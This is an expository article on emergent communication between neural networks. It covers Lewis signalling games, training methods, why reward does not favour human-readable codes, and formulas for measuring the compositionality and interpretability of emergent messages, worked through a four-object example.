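# Human-readable concepts in neural networks trained to communicate

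## How networks learn to communicate, and what a readable concept is

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning in which researchers give two or more neural networks a task that depends on exchanging messages, and the networks develop the messages through training. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them bit by bit until the program does its task well. The symbols in these messages start out meaningless. If training works, one network learns to produce symbols that lead the other to the right answer, and researchers call the resulting code an emergent language. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Mortensen, 2024) traces work of this kind with modern networks back to 2016 and 2017.

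When two networks must agree on labels for photographs, the labels may not stand for things that people recognise. The networks might well use one symbol for dogs and another for cars, a distinction that people also find worth naming, but they might just as well use a symbol for some pattern of brightness that nobody has ever had reason to name. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, compare decoding such a language to linguistic fieldwork among aliens, where nothing guarantees that the universals of human communication apply.

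### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis set out the underlying game in his book *Convention* (1969). A sender who knows the state of the world can give a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and has to act. In Lewis's example from the American Revolution, the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere acts on what he sees. Two lanterns mean "by sea" because both men follow the same convention, not because the lanterns resemble the sea.

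*Communication and Representation* (2020) explains that Lewis assumed common interest, common knowledge and rational choice on both sides. For networks, a shared reward provides the common interest, and training replaces the reasoning that Lewis assumed.

Most experiments use a version called the referential game, in which the receiver must pick the sender's target out of several candidates, using only the message. The candidates that are not the target are distractors. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, ran one of the first such games with real photographs. A round went like this:

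1. The program drew two photographs of different things, say a dog and a car, from a stock covering 463 everyday concepts, and marked one of them as the target.
2. The sender received both photographs, in the form of numbers that an existing image-recognition network had computed from them, with the target always in first place. It gave a score to every symbol in a vocabulary of 10 or 100, turned the scores into probabilities, and drew one symbol.
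3. The receiver got the symbol and the same two photographs, in random order so that position gave nothing away. It computed how well the symbol matched each photograph and picked one.
4. If the pick was the target, both networks got a reward of 1. Otherwise both got 0.

The two networks shared no weights, and no one told them what any symbol should mean. After 50,000 training iterations, every pair succeeded in at least 99 per cent of test games.

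Researchers have since varied almost every part of this setup. In the textbook version that Mortensen describes, the sender receives only the target and the message is a string of symbols. *CtD* (2026) focuses on games with several targets at once. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) draws a new sender and receiver from a population for each interaction. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), the players are language models whose weights never change. The optimisation alters their written instructions instead, but the score is still 1 or 0.

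In a small example, there are four objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. A message has two positions, each filled with a or b, so the possible messages are aa, ab, ba and bb. One code that works uses the first position for colour (a for red, b for blue) and the second for shape (a for square, b for circle).

| Object | Message |
|---|---|
| red square | aa |
| red circle | ab |
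| blue square | ba |
| blue circle | bb |

Many other assignments would earn exactly the same reward.

In a reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must rebuild the sender's input from the message. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives formulas for both the reconstruction and referential objectives. The reconstruction objective is the average distance between the input and the receiver's copy of it, and involves no other object. The referential objective compares the target's score with that of the highest-scoring distractor, and applies a penalty unless the target scores higher by some margin.

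Suppose that, of the four objects, the target is the red square and the only distractor is the blue square. The receiver can then identify the target from the first letter alone. In a reconstruction game, the receiver needs both letters every time. It may also get partial credit for a near miss, since a red circle is closer to a red square than a blue circle is, at least if distance is the number of attributes that differ.

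The message also depends on what the sender receives. A sender that receives both the target and the distractor can send a message that distinguishes between those two, while a sender that receives only the target needs a message that works against distractors in general.

### Training a network to send symbols

Training normally works by gradient descent, in which the program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Discrete symbols make this difficult. A small change to the sender's weights either leaves the symbol and the error unchanged or switches the symbol outright, so there is no slope for gradient descent to follow.

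Lazaridou and colleagues got round the problem with reinforcement learning, and specifically with a rule called REINFORCE. Write p(m | x) for the probability that the sender produces message m when its input is x, and R for the reward. The rule rests on the identity

∇E[R] = E[ R · ∇ log p(m | x) ]

where ∇ stands for the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and E for an average over many rounds. The left side is what the researcher wants, the direction that improves average reward. The right side needs only things that the program can observe: which message the sender produced, how probable it was, and whether the round succeeded. In practice, a rewarded message becomes more probable for that input. Many versions also subtract the average reward first, so that a failure makes the message less probable.

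An untrained sender in the four-object game produces each message about a quarter of the time, whatever the object. Suppose it sends ab for the red circle, and the receiver, choosing at random between two candidates, picks correctly. The update makes the sender more likely to send ab for red circles and the receiver more likely to choose red circles when it receives ab. Half of all rounds succeed by luck at this stage, so most of these updates cancel out. But once the receiver even slightly favours the red circle on receiving ab, that message succeeds more often than the others when the red circle is the target, and training strengthens the preference until a chance early association becomes a convention.

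The other common method replaces the symbol, during training only, with a smooth approximation. The best known is Gumbel-softmax. For each symbol i the sender computes

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

where pᵢ is the symbol's probability, gᵢ is a random number that makes the result behave like a random draw, and τ is a setting known as the temperature. At a high temperature the message is a blend, perhaps 0.7 of a and 0.3 of b. As the temperature falls, nearly all the weight goes to one symbol. Because the blend changes smoothly with the weights, the receiver's error can pass back through the message and correct the sender directly. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) trains its pairs this way, in a set-up it describes as about as "vanilla" as any in the literature.

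The choice affects how far we can treat the sender and receiver as separate parties. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that if the message is a list of continuous numbers, the two amount to one large network, each with access to the other's internal states. They stay separate, much as people are, when the message is made of discrete symbols and reward is the only feedback. Gumbel-softmax is in between, because corrections pass from receiver to sender during training even though the finished sender produces ordinary symbols. Under either method, the reward does not depend on whether a person can understand the messages.

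### What it takes for a concept to be readable

A category is a set of inputs that a network treats alike, either by sending the same symbol for all of them in its messages or by computing similar internal activations for them. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces for an input. A category is human-readable when a person can state what belongs to it and correctly predict which new inputs the network will put in it.

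Prediction is the hard part. Someone who sees ten photographs that share a symbol will probably come up with a theory of what the symbol means, but the theory is useful only if it also identifies an eleventh photograph with the same symbol.

Readability also depends on the reader. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a particular user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to think. For example, a model's concept of size matches a person's if enlarging an apple raises the model's score for size whenever it raises the person's, though not necessarily by the same amount. The user must also be able to reason with the combined concepts, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions, however precise. Under this definition, a category that looks like noise to most people could still be readable to a radiologist.

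A readable concept need not be natural. Suppose the first letter in the four-object game still gives the colour, but the second is "a" for the red square and the blue circle and "b" for the other two. The code is then aa, ab, bb, ba, and the networks win as often with it as with the code in the table. No language has an everyday word for "red square or blue circle", but the category is still readable because anyone can state the rule in one line and apply it without error.

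Discussions of emergent language often conflate three claims: that the message is readable, that the internal category behind it is readable, and that the message accurately reflects the category the network uses. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

An unreadable message can stand for an ordinary category. In a 2017 experiment by Havrylov and Titov, cited by Lazaridou and Baroni, the sender's "word" for pizza was 5261 2250 5211. The sender's 5261 appeared with food, 2250 with baked food and 5211 with pizzas, so each number narrowed the category further. Such messages are unreadable only because they lack a dictionary, and researchers can compile one by recording which symbols the sender uses for which inputs.

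The opposite case is more troubling because it is easy to miss. In the photograph game, objects that shared a symbol belonged to the same human category (mammals, weapons and so on) more often than chance would produce, so a reader could easily mistake the symbols for words for those categories. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game, trained new pairs on the photographs, and then tested them on random noise. The best pair still succeeded 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Since random noise contains no mammals, the networks must have been comparing some low-level property of the two inputs, which Bouchacourt and Baroni call inscrutable. The symbols conveyed that comparison accurately enough for the receiver to use it, so the report becomes false only when a person translates it into English.

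A sender's report can be false even when its words and categories are both readable. Suppose the sender uses the English words "square" and "circle" and is trained only on red squares and blue circles. It could sort its inputs by colour alone and never lose a round. It would then be using "square" for the category red, and the mistake would surface only when someone presented a red circle and the sender produced "square".

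A similar worry arises with natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of language models. One model describes another model's activations in English, and its partner rebuilds the activations from that description. Denamganaï tested one such pair by altering a single claim in each description and using the rebuilding model as a stand-in for a human reader. The unaltered description scored higher only 60.2 per cent of the time, over 35 cases. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from chance. The test assumed the unaltered descriptions were true, so it does not measure how many were false. It does indicate that fluent English may give a reader little help in telling a true description from a false one.

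When people misunderstand each other, they can usually recover because they have common ground, which is the knowledge, perceptions and conventions that two parties share and can each assume the other shares. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people add to common ground as they talk by checking that each remark has been understood well enough for their current purpose. In the basic case described in *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002), it consists of what everyone in a conversation believes, believes that everyone believes, and so on.

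Two networks in training also have things in common: the photographs, the reward, and often the image-recognition network that turned the photographs into numbers. They can base a code on any of these, whether or not people have access to it. Lazaridou and colleagues gave the sender and the receiver different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as a Chihuahua for one and a Boston terrier for the other. This was meant to stop the pair from relying on details of a particular image and make them use the concept "dog" instead. Communication still succeeded in 92 to 100 per cent of test games. But when Bouchacourt and Baroni trained a pair under the same conditions and gave it random noise, it succeeded 87 per cent of the time.

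## What the communication objective rewards

Codes that group objects quite differently can earn the same reward, and in the four-object game it is possible to count them.

### Twenty-four codes with the same score

A perfect code gives each of the four objects its own message. The red square can have any of the four messages, the red circle any of the remaining three, and so on, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 perfect codes.

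In any perfect code, the letter in each position stands for a pair of objects, because two objects have an a there and the other two have a b. Four objects can be split into two pairs in only three ways: by colour, by shape, or by a mixed split that pairs the red square with the blue circle and the red circle with the blue square. The two positions must use different splits, or two objects would share a message. That leaves three combinations of splits, each with two possible orders and four ways of assigning the letters.

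| What the two positions encode | Number of codes | Example (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 8 | aa, ab, ba, bb |
| Colour and the mixed split | 8 | aa, ab, bb, ba |
| Shape and the mixed split | 8 | aa, bb, ab, ba |

Only the 8 codes in the top row are compositional. In the other 16, one position distinguishes red squares and blue circles from the other objects.

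All 24 codes earn full reward. If a sender and receiver have a perfect code, the sender can apply any rule for exchanging messages, such as swapping ba and bb, before sending, and the receiver can undo it on arrival. The receiver then makes the same choices as before, so the reward is the same in every round, whatever the distractors. For any two of the 24 codes, some rule of this kind turns one into the other. Exchanging a and b throughout a position changes only the dictionary, but exchanging just ba and bb changes the category that the second letter stands for.

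Compositional codes are much rarer in larger worlds. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) treats them as the codes made by shuffling the values within each attribute and shuffling the attributes among the positions. With m attributes of v values each, m! × (v!)^m of the (v^m)! perfect codes are compositional. For three colours and three shapes, this is 72 out of 362,880, or one in 5,040.

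Barrett (2007), in *Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds*, considers a game of the same size. Two senders observe which of four states the world is in, and each sends a 0 or a 1 without knowing what the other has sent. The receiver must choose the one act that fits the state. If they arrive at a perfect code, each sender's signal picks out a pair of states, and the two pairs have exactly one state in common. The signals look like words for two natural properties, but an equally successful code could have divided the states differently. Barrett concludes that the kinds in such a language may be purely conventional. However, his states are perfectly symmetric, with no similarities for a code to reflect, whereas photographs of dogs and cars do have such similarities. The relabelling argument shows that reward does not select among perfect codes, but something else might.

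### When several objects share a message

A code can also be stable without earning full reward. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing alone. Lewis called a perfect code a signalling system, and every signalling system is an equilibrium. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender sends the same message, such as aa, in every state, and the receiver ignores it. Neither can do better by changing alone, because the receiver would ignore a different message too, and a message that never varies carries no information. In a partial pooling equilibrium, the messages carry some information, but at least one of them covers several states.

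Simple learners often settle on a code that doesn't distinguish every state. Barrett simulated a sender with an urn for every state and a receiver with an urn for every signal. Each player drew a ball to decide what to do and, after a success, put it back with another of the same kind. With three states and three signals, 9.6 per cent of runs still had a success rate below 80 per cent after a million plays. With eight of each, the figure was 59.4 per cent. In the three-state runs that got stuck, two signals stood for the same state and the third covered both of the others. A researcher might well look for what the two states sharing a signal had in common, but they were grouped only because of the history of the run. The learning rule was part of the cause, since removing balls after failures more than doubled the chance of a perfect code in the eight-state game.

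When there are fewer messages than objects, some objects must share a message. Suppose the sender in the four-object game has a single letter and receives only the target, and the program draws one distractor at random from the other three objects. The receiver picks the candidate that fits the letter, and guesses if both fit.

If the letter gives the colour and the target is the red square, the distractor is blue in two cases out of three, and the receiver is certain to be right. In the remaining case it is the red circle, and the receiver has to guess:

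2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6

Now let a mean "red square or blue circle" and b mean the other two. With the red square as target, the distractor is a red circle or a blue square in two cases out of three, and the receiver is again certain to be right. In the remaining case it is the blue circle, and the receiver has to guess:

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6

The calculation is the same for every target, but the size of the categories does matter. If a means "red square" and b covers the other three objects, the receiver is always right when the target is the red square and right two-thirds of the time otherwise, for an overall accuracy of 3/4.

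A different choice of distractors can break the tie, sometimes in favour of the category that is harder for people to interpret. Suppose that, to make the game harder, the program draws only distractors that differ from the target in exactly one attribute, colour or shape with equal probability. Naming the colour now succeeds 3 times in 4. The mixed category succeeds every time, because changing one attribute of a red square or a blue circle always produces a red circle or a blue square. If the distractor always differs in both attributes, colour succeeds every time and the mixed category does no better than guessing. O'Connor (2016), in *Games and Kinds*, uses evolutionary models of signalling to make the general point that when success depends on something other than clusters of shared properties, we have no reason to expect terms to track those clusters.

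Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, prove a general version of the tie. Their distractors may happen to be identical to the target, which lowers both codes in the example from 5/6 to 3/4. They score the receiver by the probability it gives to the right candidate. With one distractor and the best possible receiver, the sender does best by minimising

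Σₘ P(m)²

where P(m) is the share of inputs that get message m. The inputs themselves appear nowhere in this sum. It is smallest when all messages are equally common, so a sender could allot photographs to messages by lottery, in equal numbers, and still be optimal. The proof does assume a receiver with no limit on what it can learn, including the results of the lottery.

The same authors prove that reconstruction games are different. In these games, the receiver's best answer is the average of all the inputs that share the message, and the loss is the average squared distance between that answer and the true input. Suppose the red square is (0, 0), the red circle is (0, 1), the blue square is (1, 0) and the blue circle is (1, 1). If the message means "red", the best answer is (0, ½) and the loss is ¼. If it means "red square or blue circle", the best answer is (½, ½) and the loss is ½. This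 answer is also the average of all four objects, so the receiver does no better than it would with no message.

Reconstruction therefore favours categories of similar inputs, but only when messages are scarce. With a message for every object, all 24 perfect codes rebuild every object exactly, so reconstruction again favours none of them. Ben Zion and colleagues also prove that if the receiver is reasonably accurate and its output cannot change too sharply between similar messages, then the sender that suits it best will, on average, use similar messages for similar inputs. In all these results, "similar" means close together in the numbers that the networks receive. Ben Zion and colleagues assume that this closeness reflects meaning, and they acknowledge that the assumption may not hold for raw pixels without additional measures.

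### Limited capacity and the information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a more general way to ask which distinctions are worth a word when a vocabulary cannot make them all. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, apply it to word meanings. The best code is the one that minimises

I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

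The symbols stand for the following:

- U is the thing in the world that the sender has in mind, such as a particular object.
- M is the sender's meaning. Each meaning m is a list of probabilities m(u), one for each thing u, so it can include some uncertainty about which thing it is.
- W is the word. The code consists of the probabilities q(w | m) of using word w for meaning m, and these are what the minimisation adjusts.
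- I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. I(M;W) measures the complexity of the code, and I(W;U) measures how much a word tells an ideal receiver about the world.
- β is a number, zero or greater, that sets how much complexity a bit of accuracy is worth.

A word cannot carry more information about the world than it carries about the sender's meaning. So if β is 1 or less, the reward for accuracy never exceeds the penalty for the information it requires, and using a single word for everything scores at least as well as any other code. As β grows without limit, every meaning gets its own word. In between, the number of categories depends on β. Where the boundaries fall also depends on two inputs not shown in the formula: p(m), how often the sender needs each meaning, and the probabilities m(u), which determine what counts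 as similar.

The first influence on the best code is need, meaning how often the sender has to name each object. Changing need can change the best code even when the objects stay the same. Suppose there are four objects and only two words, and the sender always knows exactly which object it means. M and U are then the same, and the objective becomes (1 − β) I(M;W). For β above 1, the best code is whichever uses its two words most evenly. If all four objects come up equally often, colour, shape and the mixed split each convey one bit, the same tie as in the referential game. If the red square instead comes up half the time and the other three a sixth of the time each, a word for "red" covers two-thirds of cases, and naming the colour conveys only 0.92 bits. Using one word for the red square and another for everything else conveys a full bit.

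The effect of similarity shows up when the objects are equally common again but the sender is slightly unsure which one it is looking at. Each meaning puts a probability of 0.7 on the right object, 0.2 on the object of the same colour but the other shape, and 0.1 on the object of the same shape but the other colour. The objective now depends on how much of this probability falls on objects named by the other word.

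| Split | Probability across the boundary | Complexity, I(M;W) | Accuracy, I(W;U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Shape | 0.2 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Mixed | 0.3 | 1 bit | 0.12 bits |

Splitting by colour works best because this sender seldom mistakes one colour for the other. A sender that tended to confuse red squares with blue circles could do best with the mixed split, and that split would be the natural category for that sender.

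Zaslavsky and colleagues took both inputs from people, measuring similarity in a standard model of human colour perception and estimating how often each colour needs a name from naming data in human languages. With those inputs, human colour vocabularies come close to the theoretical optimum. This is good evidence about people, but a network with different sensors and a different job would have a different optimum. Even human inputs do not guarantee human categories. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024) generated random colour vocabularies that were all highly efficient, yet 38 per cent of them were unlike any human system in the data.

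### Assumptions that would favour readable codes

Trained codes are less arbitrary than the theory allows them to be. Ben Zion and colleagues trained pairs of networks on images of coloured shapes and measured how much the inputs behind each message varied. After reconstruction training, the variance was 48 per cent lower than when they reassigned inputs to messages at random. After referential training it was still 18 per cent lower, although a random assignment can be optimal in that game. Something other than the reward seems to have led the networks to use the same message for similar inputs.

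One candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to favour simple functions over complex ones. Compositional codes have short descriptions. Picking out one perfect code for three colours and three shapes takes about 18.5 bits (log₂ 362,880), but only about 6.2 bits (log₂ 72) if the code is known to be compositional. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* derives upper bounds of this kind for any number of attributes and values, and a counting argument shows that most other codes cannot have descriptions much shorter than their bound. This proves that compositional codes have shorter descriptions than most others, but only when the descriptions start from colour and shape. If each object is described by its colour and its side of the mixed split instead, the codes in the middle row of the first table have the short descriptions.

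It is less certain that training finds the short codes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how networks change during training, investigates the origin of simplicity bias with a toy task that its author calls deliberately constrained. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues treat learning as compression and find that networks select features in the order their theory predicts, though their benchmark is partly synthetic and does not involve communication. Under their theory, the simplest feature may also be a trivial shortcut that only more data would rule out. Two networks that compare the brightness of two photographs may be showing simplicity bias at its strongest.

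Simplicity alone would favour using one message for everything. In *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013) simulated idealised learners with four meanings and four messages, allowing all 256 possible codes, including those that reuse a message. When new learners kept replacing old ones and ambiguity carried no penalty, codes with a single message took over. When the same two players kept talking and ambiguity was penalised, they kept the unsystematic code they had started with. Compositional codes took over only when there were both new learners and a penalty. But the learners began with a preference for codes that matched each attribute to its own position in the message. The simulation shows the effects of that preference but doesn't test whether neural networks have it.

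*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports that new networks learned an emergent language more easily the more compositional it was, even when their design differed from that of the original pair. This advantage can shape a code only if new networks have to learn it, which doesn't happen when a fixed pair trains together. The advantage also depends on the task. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) wrote two codes by hand for objects with two attributes of 31 values each. One code gave the two values, and the other gave their sum and difference modulo 31. A receiver that had to recover the values learned the first code in 5.3 passes through the data and the second in 20.1. When the receiver had to output the sum and difference instead, the first code took 20.1 passes and the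 second took 5.5. With only two values per attribute, the sum is the same as the mixed split.

Human languages seem to avoid a similar kind of category. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) discuss the proposed universal that no language has a simple word for "an even number of". Adding one person to a group changes whether its size is even or odd, much as changing either attribute of an object moves it across the mixed split. They propose ease of learning and efficient communication as explanations for such universals, but caution that their models are idealisations.

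Shared perception would help most, because both the reconstruction theorem and the bottleneck take similarity as given. If inputs that are similar to a network are also similar to a person, the theorem implies that a reconstruction code with a limited number of messages will tend to group things that look alike to the person. That condition is a factual claim about each network, and no theorem establishes it. Training on photographs of familiar things does not establish it either, as shown by the pairs of networks that still succeeded when the inputs were random noise. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world leads very different learners to the same categories. If true, it would supply the missing justification, but it is still a conjecture.

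## Measuring concept structure from the messages

After training, researchers can give the sender every object, record the message it produces for each, and look for structure in the list. They can do this by eye for four objects, but some worlds have 10,000 or more, and for those they rely on formulas. Most of the formulas compare the messages with descriptions of the objects that the researchers wrote in advance, such as each object's colour and shape.

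### Distances and positions

Topographic similarity is the most common of these measures. It is high when similar objects get similar messages:

topographic similarity = ρ[ d(x, x′), d(m, m′) ]

Here x and x′ are two objects, m and m′ are their messages, and ρ is the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of pairs of objects by one distance matches their ranking by the other. The distance between objects is usually the number of attributes on which they differ. The distance between messages is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of symbols that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one message into the other. Neuroscientists compare stimuli with brain activity in the same way and call this representational similarity analysis.

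The four objects make six pairs. Four pairs differ in one attribute, and two pairs (red square with blue circle, red circle with blue square) differ in both. In the code aa, ab, ba, bb, the messages for two objects differ in as many letters as the objects differ in attributes, so the correlation is 1. In the code aa, ab, bb, ba, the messages that differ in both letters belong to the two squares and to the two circles, which differ only in colour, and the correlation is −0.5. All 24 possible perfect codes communicate equally well and are readable, but the 8 that use one letter for colour and the other for shape score 1, while the other 16 score −0.5, giving an average of 0.

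Topographic similarity gives no indication of which part of a message carries which attribute. Chaabouni and colleagues, in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, proposed two stricter measures. Positional disentanglement is

posdis = average over positions j of [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the symbol in position j, a₁ is the attribute about which that symbol carries the most information, a₂ is the runner-up, and H(sⱼ) is the entropy of the symbol, the number of bits by which it varies. A position that gives the colour and nothing else contributes 1, and a position that is equally informative about two attributes contributes 0. Both letters of aa, ab, ba, bb contribute 1. In aa, ab, bb, ba, the first letter still gives the colour and contributes 1. The second letter is a for half the red objects and half the blue ones, and for half the squares and half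 the circles, so it carries no information about either attribute by itself and contributes 0. The average is 0.5, and the same goes for all 16 codes that use the mixed split.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula, but with the number of times each symbol occurs in the message instead of the symbol in each position, and averages over the vocabulary. It suits codes in which order doesn't matter, as in "cats and dogs". In the four-object game, it ranks the codes in the wrong order. The codes that use one position for colour and the other for shape score 0, because they use the same letters in both positions and the number of a's therefore gives equal information about the two attributes. The other 16 codes score 1/3, because the number of a's reveals one attribute. In aa, ab, bb, ba, for example, the circles have exactly one a and the squares have two or none.

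Giving each position its own letters, a and b for the first and c and d for the second, restores the expected order. The codes for colour and shape then score 1, and the others score 0.5. This respelling doesn't change any category, so the jump from 0 to 1 is not evidence about concepts.

Chaabouni and colleagues wrote three miniature languages by hand to show how much the measures can differ. One had a perfect positional score and a bag-of-symbols score of 0.42, while another had a perfect bag-of-symbols score and a positional score of 0.43. Across the languages their trained networks produced, the correlation between topographic similarity and positional disentanglement was only 0.08. Topographic similarity and the bag-of-symbols score also tended to fall as the number of possible messages rose, so comparing scores from experiments with different vocabulary sizes or message lengths is risky.

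### Rebuilding messages from parts

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, took a different route. His measure, tree reconstruction error, comes from trying to rebuild the messages out of reusable parts:

TRE = (1/n) Σᵢ δ( f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ) ), where f̂(red, square) = η(red) ∗ η(square)

The actual message for object i is f(xᵢ), and dᵢ is the researcher's description of that object. Each term in the description gets a part, η, and the composition function ∗ combines the parts into a predicted message. The program adjusts the parts to minimize the distance δ between the predicted and actual messages. An error of 0 means the parts reproduce every message exactly.

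For the four objects, we can represent a as (1, 0) and b as (0, 1), let ∗ add a contribution for colour to a contribution for shape, and let δ be the sum of the absolute differences. The code aa, ab, ba, bb then has an error of 0. For the code aa, ab, bb, ba, no choice of contributions can reproduce all the second letters. Because contributions add up, the predictions for the red square and the blue circle must have the same total as those for the red circle and the blue square, but the true second letters are both a for the first pair and both b for the second. The lowest possible average error is 1, which the program can reach by predicting half an a and half a b as the second letter for every object.

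If the composition function ∗ may be any function, it can include the rule "write a for red with square or blue with circle", and all 24 codes score 0. Andreas proves that this always happens when every object has its own description, so the measure is informative only if the researcher restricts ∗ beforehand. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, found that even random codes had a low error when the composition function was a small neural network. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) points out that the evaluator chooses both the distance and the composition function, and that the method assumes prior knowledge of how the inputs break down into parts.

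A sender can also get a low error with messages that carry no information about the objects. If it produces aa for every object, its error is 0, because the parts have only one message to reproduce. When Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to describe pairs of objects, the languages with lower error tended to earn less reward, largely because many of them were trivial codes of this sort.

He also checked the measure against people's judgements of English compounds, using a language model's learned vectors for words and phrases. Phrases such as "application form" and "polo shirt" had low error, and "nest egg" and "lip service" had high error. The correlation with human ratings was in the expected direction but modest, at −0.34.

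### Matching messages to human labels

Other measures start from labels. Cluster purity treats all the objects that share a message as a cluster and counts how many of them carry the cluster's most common label:

purity = (1/N) Σₘ maxₗ n(m, l)

where N is the number of objects and n(m, l) is the number that have both message m and label l. With a single letter that gives the colour, purity for colour labels is 1. With a single letter that gives the side of the mixed split, purity is ½ for colour labels and ½ for shape labels, the lowest possible value for two equally common labels. Purity goes up whenever the sender divides the objects more finely, and with one message per object it is 1 for any labels whatever.

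Adjusted mutual information corrects for this kind of inflation:

AMI = ( I(M;L) − E[I] ) / ( max(H(M), H(L)) − E[I] )

Here M is the message, L is the label, and E[I] is the average mutual information when the same messages are assigned at random. If the labels are full phrases such as "red square" and each object appears several times in the test, all 24 perfect codes score 1. The formula treats "red square" and "red circle" as unrelated labels, so the score does not depend on whether their messages share a part.

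Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, wanted a measure that would produce a dictionary as well as a score. They count how often each emergent word w occurs in messages about each human concept c, and call this q(w, c). An algorithm then pairs words with concepts, using each word and each concept at most once, so that the pairs B have the largest possible total:

CBM = max over B of Σ q(w, c) / Q

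For each message, Q adds the larger of the number of words and the number of concepts. The measure ignores position, so the four-object codes again need separate letters for each position. The code for colour and shape pairs a with red, b with blue, c with square and d with circle, and scores 1. The code ac, ad, bd, bc, which uses colour and the mixed split, scores 0.75. The algorithm still has to pair c and d with something, and "square" and "circle" are as good as any concept left over. The dictionary then pairs c with "square", which is right for the red square and wrong for the blue circle. Someone who saw only the score might mistake c for a slightly noisy word for squares.

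Carmeli and colleagues tested the measure in games in which the sender had to describe a whole set of targets, such as all the red triangles among the candidates. One world consisted of images with 17 concepts for shape, colour and position, and another of synthetic objects with 50 concepts. They trained the pairs either with Gumbel-softmax or with a "quantised" channel, in which each word is a short string of binary digits. Some of their results were:

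| World, channel and concepts per description | Words used | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | AMI | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, Gumbel-softmax, one | 11 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Synthetic, Gumbel-softmax, one | 18 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Synthetic, quantised, one | 50 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Synthetic, quantised, up to four | 64 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

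In the first row, the best dictionary covers 10 of the 17 concepts and translates about 62 per cent of the messages correctly. This measure is close to the definition of readability as successful prediction, although the dictionary and its score come from the same examples. In the second and third rows, which describe the same world, changing the channel nearly doubles the dictionary score but lowers topographic similarity from 0.45 to 0.07. Two researchers who each used only one of these measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions. In the last row, the networks still succeed fairly often, but a one-to-one dictionary accounts for less than a quarter of what they send.

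To help explain the score, Carmeli and colleagues also report how often one word stands for several concepts, how often a word has no concept of its own, and how often a concept has no word. In the second row, at least 32 of the 50 concepts have no word, because the sender uses only 18 words. But the method needs a correct human phrase for every example, and synonyms lower a language's score even though a person can easily learn that two words mean the same thing.

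A dictionary of single words also misses meanings that depend on several symbols at once. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, look for patterns of symbols instead. Their algorithm does the following:

1. It groups the messages by the value of one attribute, for example all messages about red objects and all messages about blue objects.
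2. Within each group it finds the positions where the symbol never changes.
3. If several positions vary together, it records the combination.
4. It discards positions that hold the same symbol in every group, since these cannot distinguish anything.

For the code aa, ab, ba, bb, grouping by colour shows that the first letter is always a for red and b for blue, and grouping by shape gives two more rules for the second letter. For aa, ab, bb, ba, the algorithm finds the two colour rules but none for shape. It can still find rules for the second letter if the researcher thinks of the right property and supplies it as a candidate. Vanderplaetse and colleagues allow this through "hyperattributes", which are yes-or-no properties built from the basic ones, such as "is a red square or a blue circle".

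They tried the algorithm on two image worlds, with ten senders and ten receivers in each condition. The first world had simple drawings of two shapes in some spatial relation. In one condition the messages had ten positions, seven of which never changed, and the algorithm extracted six rules from the other three. One pattern meant that both shapes were filled in, whatever the shapes were. No pattern gave the spatial relation. Such rules are easy to read, but the receivers in this condition found the target only 24 per cent of the time.

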